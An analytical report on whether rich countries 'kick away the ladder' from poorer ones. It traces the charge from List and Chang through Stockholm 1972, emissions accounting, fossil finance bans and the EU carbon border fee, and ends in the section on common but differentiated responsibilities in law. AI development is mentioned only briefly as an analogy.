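# The ladder-kicking charge in climate negotiations, and whether differentiated responsibilities could answer the same suspicion about slowing AI

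## The charge of kicking away the ladder and how it entered climate talks

"Kicking away the ladder" is an accusation poorer countries make against richer ones, that they want to deny others the means by which they rose themselves. Economists first made this charge about tariffs. Since the early 1970s, governments of developing countries have made it about environmental limits, especially those on greenhouse gases, because today's rich countries industrialised on coal, oil and gas. The main answer in climate diplomacy is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share a duty to deal with a global problem, but not an equal one. Any agreement to slow AI development could raise a similar suspicion, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models.

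### Tariffs: List and Chang

The image comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who wrote in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) that anyone who has reached the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". He was writing about Britain, which by his account built up its manufacturing and shipping behind protective duties and navigation laws, and whose ministers once said so openly. When they prohibited imports of Indian manufactures in 1721, they declared that a nation could grow rich and powerful only by importing raw materials and exporting finished goods. Once no competitor could match British industry, British statesmen began recommending free trade to everyone else. List accused them of deliberately using Adam Smith's arguments to hide the policy that had worked for Britain, and pointed to the corn laws, which kept foreign grain out of Britain while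 its ministers urged Continental countries to open their markets.

List also recorded a calmer version of the complaint. The British statesman George Canning travelled to Paris to persuade the French minister Villèle to lower French duties. Villèle reportedly answered that more foreign competition suited an industry as advanced as England's, that French industry still needed protection, and that France would follow the English example when it could withstand the competition. Villèle was asking for time, and his argument does not depend on English bad faith.

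In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) revived the charge against the governments and international lenders then pressing developing countries to open their markets and adopt strong patent laws. He argued that almost all of today's rich countries had used tariffs and subsidies while they were developing. The United States is his most striking case, because it later became the chief advocate of free trade. It was the most heavily protected economy in the world between the Civil War and the Second World War. President Ulysses Grant responded to British advice by predicting that America would adopt free trade within 200 years, after it had got everything it could out of protection. Chang cited growth rates as evidence of harm. Income per person in developing countries grew by 3% a year between 1960 and 1980, and by half that over the next two decades, when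 the pressure to liberalise increased.

In a longer version, *The real lesson for developing countries*, Chang says that rich countries are kicking away the ladder "whether intentionally or not". His charge depends only on the effect of what rich countries do, whereas List alleged a deception.

The main objection is that protection accompanied growth, but no one has shown that it caused that growth. Reviewing Chang's book, the trade economist Douglas Irwin (2004) noted that the United States started out wealthy and literate, with widespread land ownership, secure property and a large internal market, and might have prospered in spite of its tariffs. He cited work by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who found that the country overtook Britain mostly by raising productivity in services, which tariffs on manufactures did not protect. Irwin also objected that Chang studied countries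 that succeeded without checking whether countries that failed had protected their industries even more.

Later statistical work has mostly supported Irwin. *A Quantitative Failure* (Macdonald, 2025), a critique in a student journal, cites a study by Klein and Meissner in which American tariffs lowered manufacturing productivity by making imported inputs more expensive. It also cites research on 85 French administrative districts, where the 1892 tariff reduced primary school enrolment. Chang's growth figures have the weakness Irwin described, since much besides trade policy changed between the two periods. None of this changes the historical record of what Britain and the United States did, but it does mean that a country can be hypocritical in withholding a policy that would not have helped anyone much.

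Irwin also argued that the ladder was largely still in place. World trade rules allowed protection to aid development, and many poorer countries had used it in the 1950s and 1960s. A good number later abandoned it because its results were disappointing.

### Founex and Stockholm

The argument entered environmental talks when the United Nations called a Conference on the Human Environment for June 1972 in Stockholm. Public concern about pollution had begun in industrial countries, and many people in developing countries doubted that it had much to do with them. According to the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971), the conference's organisers therefore gathered 27 experts in June 1971 at Founex, near Geneva, to work out how the environment related to development.

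*In Defence of the Earth* (1981), a collection from the UN's environment programme, reprints the panel's report. The panel wrote that development had caused the main environmental problems in rich countries, but was "essentially a cure" for those in poor countries, which were bad water and housing, malnutrition and disease. It did not excuse poor countries from caring about pollution, and it advised them to learn from the mistakes of the countries that had industrialised first.

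It then set out what developing countries feared. Rich countries might tax or ban imports made under laxer environmental standards, which the panel called a "neo-protectionism". Domestic lobbies would support these barriers, and a humanitarian concern could easily turn into a selfish one. Rich countries might divert aid money to cleaning up their own cities, and donors might delay dams and factories by applying their own standards to them. Cleaner technology would cost more, though the panel had only vague estimates of 5 to 20 per cent. The panel allowed that some of these fears might be no more than "the inherent fears of the weak", but still said rich countries had a duty to reassure poorer ones. It agreed that poorer countries would need additional money but judged a special fund premature.

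Brazil did more than any other country to turn these worries into a diplomatic position. In *Stockholm Rio Johannesburg* (2009), the Brazilian diplomat André Corrêa do Lago describes the work of its representatives on the preparatory committee from 1970 onwards. Miguel Ozório de Almeida, who led the later stages, argued that responsibility for the environment grows with economic development, so the richest nations have the most and the poorest almost none. He held that a poor country's main responsibility was to grow. When some delegations proposed holding certain natural resources in a "World Trust", he replied that countries asked to share their resources should also get a share of economic power, industrial productivity and financial control. He argued that poor countries should reject the trust because rich countries would never agree to those terms.

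The Brazilians also questioned motives. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, the country's ambassador to the UN, complained that the first plans for the conference would have enshrined the gap between rich and poor. His successor spoke of "a pseudo-scientific outlook to justify non-development". The American delegate, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, called such talk paranoid, and Ozório replied by reading aloud from the documents he meant. In October 1971 Brazil began negotiating a draft resolution with the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc developing countries had formed at the UN in 1964. The General Assembly passed it by 85 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions.

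Brazil's government had its own reasons. Corrêa do Lago writes that the military regime depended on rapid growth for its support, associated environmentalism with the left, and was determined to protect its plans for the Itaipu dam, which was to be the world's largest hydroelectric dam. He still thinks Brazil's position has aged better than the 1972 alternative, which he summarises as conservation and population control. A government that alleges hidden interests may have some too, so the allegation has to be judged on other evidence.

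The best-remembered statement at Stockholm came from the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi. In the text in *Looking back at Stockholm 1972*, she says that many advanced countries grew rich by dominating other peoples and using up natural resources, and got their head start through "sheer ruthlessness". India could not industrialise that way, she said, because it had to respect labour rights and answer to voters, which made progress slower and more expensive. The rich looked down on Indian poverty, and yet "they warn us against their own methods". She reported misgivings that talk of ecology might distract from war and poverty, and warned against letting the fight against pollution become another business for a few companies or nations. The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi's speech at the UN* (2022), a reprint of the newspaper's original dispatch, records a standing ovation.

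Indira Gandhi is often quoted as having said that poverty is the worst polluter, but she actually asked, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" An account in The Wire compares the speech with a surviving draft and concludes that she added the line in the last days before printing. Her next sentences make a narrower point than the slogan, that people living near forests will go on poaching and stripping the vegetation until they have work and money. She also told the conference that no country was blameless and that there was no alternative to cooperation.

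The declaration that the conference adopted included much of what the developing countries had asked for. Its eleventh principle says that environmental policies should not harm the development prospects of poorer countries, and the ninth and twelfth call for money and technology on top of what those countries spend themselves. The declaration was not a treaty, so none of this was binding.

### Global warming and survival emissions

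The argument returned in a dispute over how much developing countries contributed to climate change. In its 1990–91 yearbook, the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, concluded that they contributed nearly half of global warming. In the best-known reply, *Global warming in an unequal world* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi called it "environmental colonialism" to make developing countries share the blame.

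Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to the accounting. Oceans, soils and plants absorb a large part of the greenhouse gases that people release, and the rest builds up in the air. Anyone dividing that build-up among countries has to decide whose emissions these natural sinks absorbed. As Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* explains, the institute credited each country in proportion to what it emitted, so the biggest polluters got the most credit. Agarwal and Narain wanted to share the sinks by population.

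This choice can greatly change who is held responsible for the build-up. Suppose the world has two people, one emitting 10 tonnes and the other 1 tonne, and nature absorbs 5.5 tonnes. If they are credited with that absorption in proportion to their emissions, they are responsible for 5 tonnes and 0.5 tonnes, so the low emitter's share of the build-up is about 9%. If they are credited equally, each gets 2.75 tonnes of absorption. The high emitter is then responsible for 7.25 tonnes and the low emitter for none, with 1.75 tonnes of credit unused. Agarwal and Narain proposed a worldwide system of tradeable permits, through which a country could sell its unused share to one that had exceeded its own.

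They also objected to adding up all emissions as if they were alike. According to the copy of the article on the India Environment Portal, they complained that the institute overstated gases from rice growing, farm animals and land clearing, ignored the past, and did not distinguish the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury emissions" of the rich. Methane from a subsistence farmer's paddy field is a survival emission because the farmer depends on the field for food, while exhaust from a second car is a luxury emission. Most emissions fall between these extremes and are harder to classify. A coal plant in India, for example, may power both a clinic and an air-conditioned shopping centre. Poor countries also contain rich people, so a division between countries only roughly matches a division between needs.

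### Why carbon dioxide sharpens the charge

Britain's tariffs did not limit other countries' ability to impose their own, as Germany and the United States later did. Carbon dioxide is different because it accumulates. Nature removes somewhat more than half of each year's emissions fairly quickly, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Warming therefore depends on cumulative emissions, the total released since a chosen start year, and rises by roughly 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes.

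Any temperature limit implies a fixed total of carbon dioxide emissions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific assessment body, estimated that humanity had released about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019. For an even chance of stopping at 1.5°C of warming, it could release about 500 billion more from 2020. Emissions of around 40 billion tonnes a year have already used more than half of that allowance. Whether or not they intended to, early emitters used most of the room under the limit before others had started to industrialise.

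The rounded figures below come from the Global Carbon Project, a research network that compiles national emissions. They cover carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement. The world average in 2023 was about 4.7 tonnes per person.

| | Share of world population | Share of cumulative emissions, 1750–2023 | Share of emissions in 2023 | Tonnes per person in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 24% | 13% | 14 |
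| European Union | 6% | 17% | 7% | 5.6 |
| China | 18% | 15% | 31% | 8.4 |
| India | 18% | 3–4% | 8% | 2 |
| Africa | 18% | 3% | 4% | 1 |

All the columns support the same conclusion for India and Africa, but China is harder to classify. It emits more each year than the United States and the European Union together, and more per person than the European Union, yet its share of cumulative emissions is still below its share of population. Including forest clearance raises the totals for Brazil and Indonesia and, in a 2024 count by the climate news site Carbon Brief, puts China's cumulative emissions above the European Union's. Emissions are also uneven within Africa, where South Africa alone produces roughly a quarter of the total.

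Accumulation also gives the other side an argument that British free traders never had. A poor country that gave up tariffs made room for British exports, but one that burns less coal helps to limit heat, drought and flooding that will harm its own people and hit many poor countries hardest. The limit may well benefit the countries it applies to, and a complete estimate of its burden on them has to subtract the damage it prevents.

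### The convention, its conferences and the G77

States negotiate these matters under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty adopted in 1992 and in force since 1994. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, which aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. Its members have met almost every year since 1995 at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They decide by consensus, so a large group of unpersuaded countries can hold up almost any decision.

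The G77, the largest such group, has grown to more than 130 members and usually negotiates jointly with China. Its members agree that rich countries should act first and pay, but disagree about much else. Small island states want fast emissions cuts everywhere because rising seas threaten them, while oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia stand to lose their main income from those cuts. "Global South", a looser political name for developing countries, covers the same range of interests.

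### Loss, fairness and motive

Speakers from List to Gandhi ran several complaints together, and the evidence that bears on one often has little to do with another.

One complaint, the loss claim, is that the limit slows growth in poorer countries. To support it, one must compare how a country fared under the limit with how it would have fared otherwise, a comparison Irwin found missing in Chang. High prices for clean energy would strengthen the claim, as would lenders refusing to finance a gas plant where no workable substitute exists. Cheap substitutes would weaken it, and so would a finding that the limit constrains few poor countries in practice, as Irwin said of the trade rules.

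The fairness claim is that those who caused the problem, or can best afford to act, should bear the cost. Emissions and income figures can support a conclusion only alongside a moral premise. For example, someone who thinks nobody should answer for harm they could not have foreseen might count emissions only from 1990, when governments already had clear scientific warnings. More than half of all fossil carbon dioxide has been emitted since then, so rich countries would still bear responsibility. But China's total would exceed that of the United States, while India's and Africa's would remain far lower, so the claim would become much stronger for some members of the G77 than for others.

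The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), separated four questions about fairness: who should pay to prevent warming, who should pay to cope with the warming that still occurs, how wealth would have to be distributed for the bargaining to be fair, and how to divide the remaining emissions. A treaty could divide the costs of prevention fairly even if unequal wealth had made the bargaining unfair.

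The motive claim is that those who propose the limit want to keep an advantage. It is the hardest to test, because a state can give good reasons for a self-serving policy. Private records would be the best evidence. Without them, it helps to look at whether the proposers exempt themselves, as Britain did with its corn laws, whether their own industries profit, and whether they share the technology that would make the limit bearable. The panel at Founex wanted a practical check of this kind, with the body overseeing world trade rules watching for new import barriers that governments justified on environmental grounds.

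The evidence from the early years is mixed. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Global warming in an unequal world* (1990) said that the World Resources Institute's main intention seemed to be to blame developing countries and perpetuate global inequality. Slanted accounting is weak evidence of that, since researchers can choose a bad formula without any such purpose. Before Stockholm, Britain, the United States, France and several other rich countries formed a private group to limit what the conference could achieve. Governments that saw environmental rules as a way to hold poorer countries down would have had little reason to do this. They were worried about the cost to themselves, though that doesn't show goodwill towards poorer countries either.

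A limit can do harm even when its proposers mean well, and proposers who act from self-interest can still be right about the danger. Extra time and money most directly address loss and fairness. They may also reduce suspicion, but that depends partly on how the recipients see the giver. Gandhi told the Stockholm conference that earlier attempts to narrow the gap between rich and poor had failed because donors had used aid to serve their own power.

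## Whether limits on fossil fuels hold back poorer countries

The limits poor countries face on using fossil fuels usually come from decisions made in rich countries, such as a development bank ending loans for gas plants or a customs union charging a fee on steel made with coal. No climate treaty forbids poor countries from burning coal, oil or gas. Whether climate limits slow growth in poorer countries depends on what they take away and how much a country needs fossil fuels.

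### Energy, income and emissions

Every rich country uses a lot of energy. The average American uses more than 12,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and the average Indian uses roughly a tenth of that. In sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, the average is below 200, barely enough to run an efficient refrigerator.

This pattern doesn't show that energy causes growth, since richer people also buy more energy. In *Is There Really Granger Causality Between Energy Use and Output?* (2014), Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern pooled studies that test whether energy use helps predict later output. They found no genuine predictive effect in the literature as a whole, but they did find that output drove energy use once they controlled for energy prices.

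Studies of particular places are more informative. In rural Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram (2020) offered randomly chosen households a cheap connection to the grid, and found that people valued it at far less than it cost to supply. This suggests that basic electricity does not by itself make a household rich. In India, Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell (2016) estimated that power shortages cut the average factory's revenue by 5 to 10%. Both findings concern electricity from any source, so unless fossil fuels are the cheapest way to get it, the findings don't support the claim that limiting those fuels holds back poorer countries.

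The economies of some thirty countries have grown over the past two decades while their emissions fell. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990, while its economy has grown by about 80%. The fall is smaller, but still there, when emissions from making its imports are counted. But almost all of these countries were already rich, with flat demand for electricity and old coal plants to close. A country that is connecting people to electricity for the first time has to add power stations rather than just replace old ones.

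Ethiopia's economy grew by more than 8% a year for over a decade from 2004, with nearly all its electricity coming from dams. Kenya gets around 90% of its electricity from geothermal heat, rivers, wind and sun. Both countries had favourable geography, and their total emissions still rose because they bought more diesel for lorries and made more cement. Some poor countries have grown without much fossil electricity, but hardly any have grown while their total emissions fell. That may be changing in the largest developing economies. Coal-fired generation fell in both India and China in 2025, for the first time in half a century by the analyst Lauri Myllyvirta's count, though mild weather in India helped.

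### Solar power and the price of borrowing

Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since the climate treaties took shape. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of power from large solar plants that opened in 2024 at 4.3 US cents a kilowatt-hour. The research group Ember estimated in late 2025 that storing half of a plant's daytime output for use after dark would raise this to about 7.6 cents. The investment bank Lazard's 2025 figures put the cost of power from new plants in the United States at 4.8 to 10.9 cents for gas and 7.1 to 17.3 for coal. Negotiators at the November 2026 climate conference were ready to recognise a "significant drop in the cost" of mature renewable energy, according to the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), but the conference never adopted the decision.

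World averages make solar power look cheaper than it is in poor countries, because they leave out the price of borrowing there. The owner of a solar plant pays almost the whole cost at the start, while the owner of a gas plant pays for fuel year by year. Suppose each plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt and lasts 25 years, and each kilowatt produces 1,700 kilowatt-hours a year at the solar plant and about 5,260 at the gas plant, which runs 60% of the time. If investors want a 5% return, the solar plant has to earn 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to repay them. If they want 12%, a common assumption for Africa, it has to earn 7.5 cents. The higher return raises the cost of gas power only from 6.8 cents to 7.9, including 5.5 cents for fuel. Solar power that was much cheaper than gas in Europe is therefore only slightly cheaper in Africa, and batteries would make it more expensive.

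The size of the gap in borrowing costs depends on which countries are compared. Yu (2025), in *The Intersection of Trade Policy, Climate Action, Climate Technology*, published by the advocacy group Third World Network, says that developing countries pay eight times as much as developed ones. The UN's trade and development body has given that ratio for African governments compared with Germany, but a ratio of about four compared with the United States. Either gap makes it more expensive to go without fossil fuels, so cheaper loans for solar plants would remove part of that cost without any new gas.

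Many buyers have already chosen solar. African imports of Chinese panels rose by about 60% in the year to June 2025, according to Ember, and many of those panels replace diesel generators, whose electricity costs far more than any power station's. Alternatives to gas are harder to find for making fertiliser and steel, and for cooking in homes where people now burn wood or charcoal and breathe the smoke.

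### What African gas would add to world emissions

African politicians often argue that their countries' emissions are too small to matter. About 1.2 billion people live in sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa, and they use some 230 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A modern gas plant emits around 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If the region tripled its electricity use and took all the extra power from gas, it would emit another 0.18 billion tonnes a year, or 0.5% of the world's 38 billion. In 2020, Todd Moss and Jacob Kincer of the Energy for Growth Hub, a research group in Washington, put the figure at 0.6%.

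The result depends on how far the expansion goes. The same group has proposed 1,000 kilowatt-hours per person as a minimum for a modern economy, and Europeans use about 6,000.

| Electricity per person | Population | Extra carbon dioxide if gas supplies all the growth | Share of today's world emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple today's | 1.2 billion | 0.18 billion tonnes | 0.5% |
| 1,000 kWh | 1.2 billion | 0.39 billion tonnes | 1% |
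| 1,000 kWh | 2.1 billion (about 2050) | 0.75 billion tonnes | 2% |
| 6,000 kWh | 2.1 billion (about 2050) | 4.9 billion tonnes | 13% |

Leaks make these figures worse, because natural gas is mostly methane, which warms the planet far more than carbon dioxide does while it remains in the atmosphere. If 3% of the gas escapes before it reaches the power station, the warming effect of each kilowatt-hour is about a third higher measured over a century and nearly twice as high measured over twenty years.

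The upper rows still show that stopping modest gas projects in Africa would do very little for the climate. They don't show whether gas is the cheapest way to supply the power, so they strengthen the fairness claim more than the loss claim. The bottom row is a reason not to treat the 0.5% as permanent, since a gas plant that opens in 2030 may well run until 2060.

### Ending public finance for fossil projects abroad

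At the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, 34 governments and five public lenders promised to end new direct public support by the end of 2022 for fossil fuel projects abroad that don't capture their carbon dioxide. The signatories, who included the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France and Italy, allowed exceptions consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. A few African governments signed, including Ethiopia's and Zambia's, but Nigeria, Senegal and Mozambique, which had large gas reserves to develop, did not.

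Yemi Osinbajo, then Nigeria's vice-president, had already attacked earlier bans of this kind in *The Divestment Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* article of August 2021. He wrote that Nigeria needed gas to steady a grid with a growing share of solar power and to replace wood and charcoal for cooking. He also objected that rich countries were restricting African gas while still using their own. Vijaya Ramachandran, a development economist at the Breakthrough Institute in California, stated the claim about rich countries' motives more bluntly in the title of a *Foreign Policy* article that November, *Rich Countries' Climate Policies Are Colonialism in Green*. Her best example was Norway, a major gas exporter that had joined its Nordic and Baltic neighbours in pressing the World Bank to stop financing gas.

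The Glasgow signatories do badly on the test of whether the proposers exempt themselves. Their promise covered only projects abroad, so a government could sign it and still license new gas fields at home. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the contrast sharper. In May 2022 Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, travelled to Senegal and offered to help develop its gas, some of it for Europe. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that a delegate at the latest climate conference called European demands to phase out fossil fuels hypocritical while Europe was buying African gas. Their report, a Third World Network bulletin, relies on unnamed sources.

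None of this shows a plan to keep Africa poor. Domestic politics explains the double standard at least as well as a wish to hold back competitors, although neither motive reflects well on the governments involved. Under pressure from climate campaigners, they could cut loans to foreigners with little political risk, while closing gas plants at home would have lost them votes.

Lenders did change what they financed. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a research organisation, calculated that the signatories' fossil finance abroad fell by about two-thirds from its 2019–21 average, to about $5 billion in 2023, while their support for clean energy rose by only 16%, to about $21 billion. The United States abandoned the policy under President Trump, and in 2025 its export bank again approved a $4.7 billion loan for a gas export project in Mozambique. Britain withdrew $1.15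 billion from the same project later that year. The World Bank stopped financing oil and gas extraction after 2019, with a possible exception for gas in the poorest countries. In June 2025 it confirmed it would still support some gas plants and pipelines, but its board could not agree on whether to finance extraction. African oil producers and the African Export-Import Bank have agreed to set up an energy bank.

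The fall in lending has been measured, but how much growth it cost the borrowers is not known. That would be hard to work out, because it depends on which projects would otherwise have gone ahead and whether other lenders stepped in. Some of the largest projects, like the one in Mozambique, produce gas for export, so cancelling them costs a government revenue but leaves few homes without electricity. A lack of money for new plants is also not always what limits a country's power supply. Nigeria has about 13 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly gas-fired, but its grid usually delivers 4 or 5 because of unpaid bills, weak transmission lines and interruptions in the gas supply. The case for a real loss is strongest for a gas plant that would supply local factories in a country with little hydropower, where no private bank will lend.

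### How the EU charges for a tonne of steel

The European Union requires its steelmakers to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. It fears that production will move to countries where emitting is free, which would shift emissions without reducing them, a problem economists call carbon leakage. To prevent this, the EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a fee on imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen that is meant to match what European producers pay for their emissions. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023 and have owed the fee on goods entering since 1 January 2026.

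OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*, by a price-reporting company, sets out the main terms of the calculation. In simplified form, for a tonne of steel:

Fee = (emissions − deduction) × certificate price − carbon price already paid abroad

Deduction = benchmark × CBAM factor × correction factor

The deduction exists because European steelmakers still get many of their permits free. The benchmark is the amount of carbon dioxide per tonne of product for which the EU gives free permits. The CBAM factor is the share of free permits that remains, starting at 97.5% in 2026 and falling to zero in 2034. The correction factor reduces free permits if claims exceed the number available, and it is 1 in the example below.

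An Indian blast furnace emits about 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel under the EU's counting rules. With a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes, the deduction in 2026 is 1.4 × 0.975, or about 1.37 tonnes, leaving 0.83 tonnes to pay for. The EU set the certificate price for the first quarter of 2026 at €75.36 per tonne (BigMint, *EU sets Q1 2026 CBAM price at EUR 75.36/t ($88.01)*, 2026), so the fee is about €63 per tonne of steel. At the same price in 2034, with no deduction left, it would be about €166.

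An importer without verified data from the factory pays far more, because the EU then assumes a default level of emissions and adds a markup. BigMint, an Indian market-data firm, put the cost for Indian hot-rolled coil, a standard sheet product, at over €250 a tonne. At €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, that pays for at least 3.3 tonnes after the deduction, though the blast furnace in the example emits only 2.2 tonnes before the deduction. European buyers quoted in Eurometal's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* expected more than €200, and one source called the markups "punitive". For now, whether an exporter has verified data can affect the charge more than its actual emissions do, and small firms often can't afford the verification that large firms can pay for.

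The EU has exempted importers of no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year from its carbon border charge (CBAM). This spares many small traders, but about 99% of the emissions remain covered, according to *CBAM in 2026* by Greensutra, an Indian compliance firm.

### Forecast and recorded losses

Importers will not buy certificates for 2026 until February 2027, so every figure for the cost of the fee itself is still a forecast. *The EU CBAM's real impact on India* (Assous, Barré and Oscari, 2026) compares several forecasts for India, which vary widely. One from 2021 put the cost at around €220 million a year by 2035, assuming a carbon price of €60 and emissions like those of the dirtiest European plants. One from 2024 put it at $2.9 billion, assuming a carbon price of $120.

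Assous and colleagues at Sandbag, a Brussels think tank that supports carbon pricing, estimated the cost at €762 million in 2034, using India's average emissions, its 2025 exports and a carbon price of €80. That is about 15% of the value of the covered goods, but those goods make up only 8% of India's exports to the EU, and the cost is roughly 0.02% of India's national income. Their estimate two years earlier was €1.3 billion. Much of the drop comes from lower export volumes and new official data on Indian steel plants' emissions.

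They then argued that India could supply Europe from its cleaner plants instead of sending steel with average emissions, which would reduce the fees to €407 million. European steel prices would also rise as free permits disappear, so exporters would earn more per tonne. Subtracting those extra earnings left a net cost of €79 million. With the cleaner plants that companies are already planning, this became a gain of €44 million.

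The results differ greatly by steelmaking method. In the table, "flat" steel is sheet and coil, and "long" steel is bars and similar products. Sponge iron is made by using coal or gas to turn ore into iron without melting it.

| How the steel is made | Tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel | Net gain or loss per tonne, flat | Net gain or loss per tonne, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-based sponge iron | 2.34 | −€105 | −€187 |
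| Blast furnace | 2.20 | −€94 | −€176 |
| Gas-based sponge iron | 0.7 | +€30 | −€56 |
| Scrap in an electric furnace | 0.07 | not stated | −€5 |

European producers of long steel mostly melt scrap already, so their carbon costs and their prices will hardly rise, and Indian exporters will recover little of the fee.

The low net cost depends heavily on one plant at Hazira, on the coast of Gujarat, which ArcelorMittal owns with Nippon Steel. It could make all the flat steel that India sells to Europe. If it did, the companies that make those exports now would lose the trade, and the small firms that run most of India's coal-fired sponge iron kilns would be unlikely to enter it. These businesses could lose a lot even though India as a whole would lose little. The change would also do little for the climate, since India would send its clean steel to Europe and use the rest at home. Only about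 2.5% of India's finished steel goes to the EU.

India's exports to the EU of goods covered by the EU's carbon fee fell by 17% in volume between 2023 and 2025, before the fee applied. The Indian think tank GTRI, in Free Press Journal's *EU's Carbon Tax Hits Indian Steel Exports From January 1* (2025), reported a fall in value from $7.71 billion to $5.82 billion and forecast that exporters would have to cut prices by 15 to 22% once the fee applied. Until 2026, however, importers only had to report emissions, and Turkey's covered exports grew by 66% over the same two years under the same rules. The cost of reporting may have hurt some Indian firms, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

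The best-known estimate for Africa is a loss of $25 billion a year, or 0.9% of the continent's income. It comes from a 2023 report by the London School of Economics and the African Climate Foundation, which assumes the EU charges €87 a tonne for the carbon in every product it imports. The EU has no such policy, and its present fee affects only a few countries with heavy industry, chiefly in North Africa, South Africa and Mozambique. Economists at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2022 that the fee could cost Mozambique about 1.6% of its national income, nearly all of it through one aluminium smelter. South32, the smelter's main owner, announced in 2025 that it would idle the plant in March 2026 because it could not get affordable electricity.

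Some producers may gain from the EU's carbon border fee. In the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025), Alfonso Medinilla of the European Centre for Development Policy Management calls the fee "both a constraint and a signal". He expects it to reward investment where renewable electricity and hydrogen are cheapest, including parts of Africa. Such investment depends on affordable capital, so interest rates are a problem here too.

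### The dispute over the border charge

India has told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the carbon border fee conflicts with common but differentiated responsibilities, because a steelmaker in Odisha pays the same price per tonne of carbon as one in the Ruhr. China has objected too, and Russia has opened a formal complaint at the WTO. In August 2026, environment ministers from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes all three, issued a joint statement rejecting carbon border charges as trade barriers (Choubey, 2026, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*).

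The same countries took the dispute to the yearly climate conferences. After several years of trying, they got "unilateral trade measures" onto the agenda at Belém, Brazil, in 2025, following a proposal by Bolivia on behalf of a bloc called the Like-Minded Developing Countries. According to Oxford Economics, governments there repeated that climate measures should not be a means of arbitrary discrimination in trade, and agreed to hold a dialogue on trade each year from 2026 to 2028. The agreed text does not mention the EU's fee or require anyone to change it.

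The next conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung blame European brinkmanship. They say many developing countries would have accepted the text even though they found it weak on the border charge. The charge had caused lasting resentment, but it did not prevent the deal. Governments also failed to agree on the work of a forum that examines how climate policies affect other countries' economies.

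The EU argues that it charges foreign steel no more for carbon than its own. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) describes the fee as a tool to "prevent carbon leakage and promote global decarbonisation". An exporting country can also keep the money at home by putting its own price on carbon, since the EU deducts what a producer has already paid, though it has yet to settle how to calculate the deduction. There is little past evidence of leakage, but European factories received most of their permits free in those years, so they had little reason to leave. The argument for the fee is therefore mainly about the leakage that could follow once the free permits end.

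The EU's carbon border fee looks better than the Glasgow statement by the tests of motive, because European firms pay the same carbon price and will pay it on all their emissions once their free permits run out. But the fee has no exemption for the poorest countries, and the EU has not promised them the revenue. According to EY's *European Commission publishes provisional Implementing Acts and their Annexes regarding CBAM* (2025), the rules published that December included a temporary fund for energy-intensive industries at risk of leakage. European steelmakers had also lobbied hard for protection from imports. A sincere climate policy can still have protectionist supporters, as the experts at Founex warned in 1971.

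India, which has more bargaining power than most, got some compensation in the trade agreement it reached with the EU in January 2026. The EU offered €500 million to help it reduce emissions and agreed to admit 1.6 million tonnes of its steel free of ordinary duty, but the carbon fee still applies to that steel. On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the fee to 417 more products, mostly goods containing a lot of steel or aluminium, from 2028. Daily Maverick's *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reports that they also created a procedure for suspending the fee on particular goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". A suspension would have to be justified by harm to the EU's own market. Both institutions still have to adopt these changes formally.

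## What common but differentiated responsibilities means in law

When India complains that the EU's border fee ignores common but differentiated responsibilities, it is appealing to a principle that governments first agreed on at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The phrase appears in the summit's declaration, which 178 states adopted, according to a later United Nations review. It also appears in the climate convention, which governments began signing at the same meeting. Unlike the declaration, the convention is a binding treaty, and its negotiators were more careful about the wording.

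### Principle 7 and the American reservation

In Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states promise to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem. The principle says they have common but differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries "acknowledge the responsibility that they bear" in the pursuit of sustainable development because their societies put pressure on the global environment and because they command technology and money.

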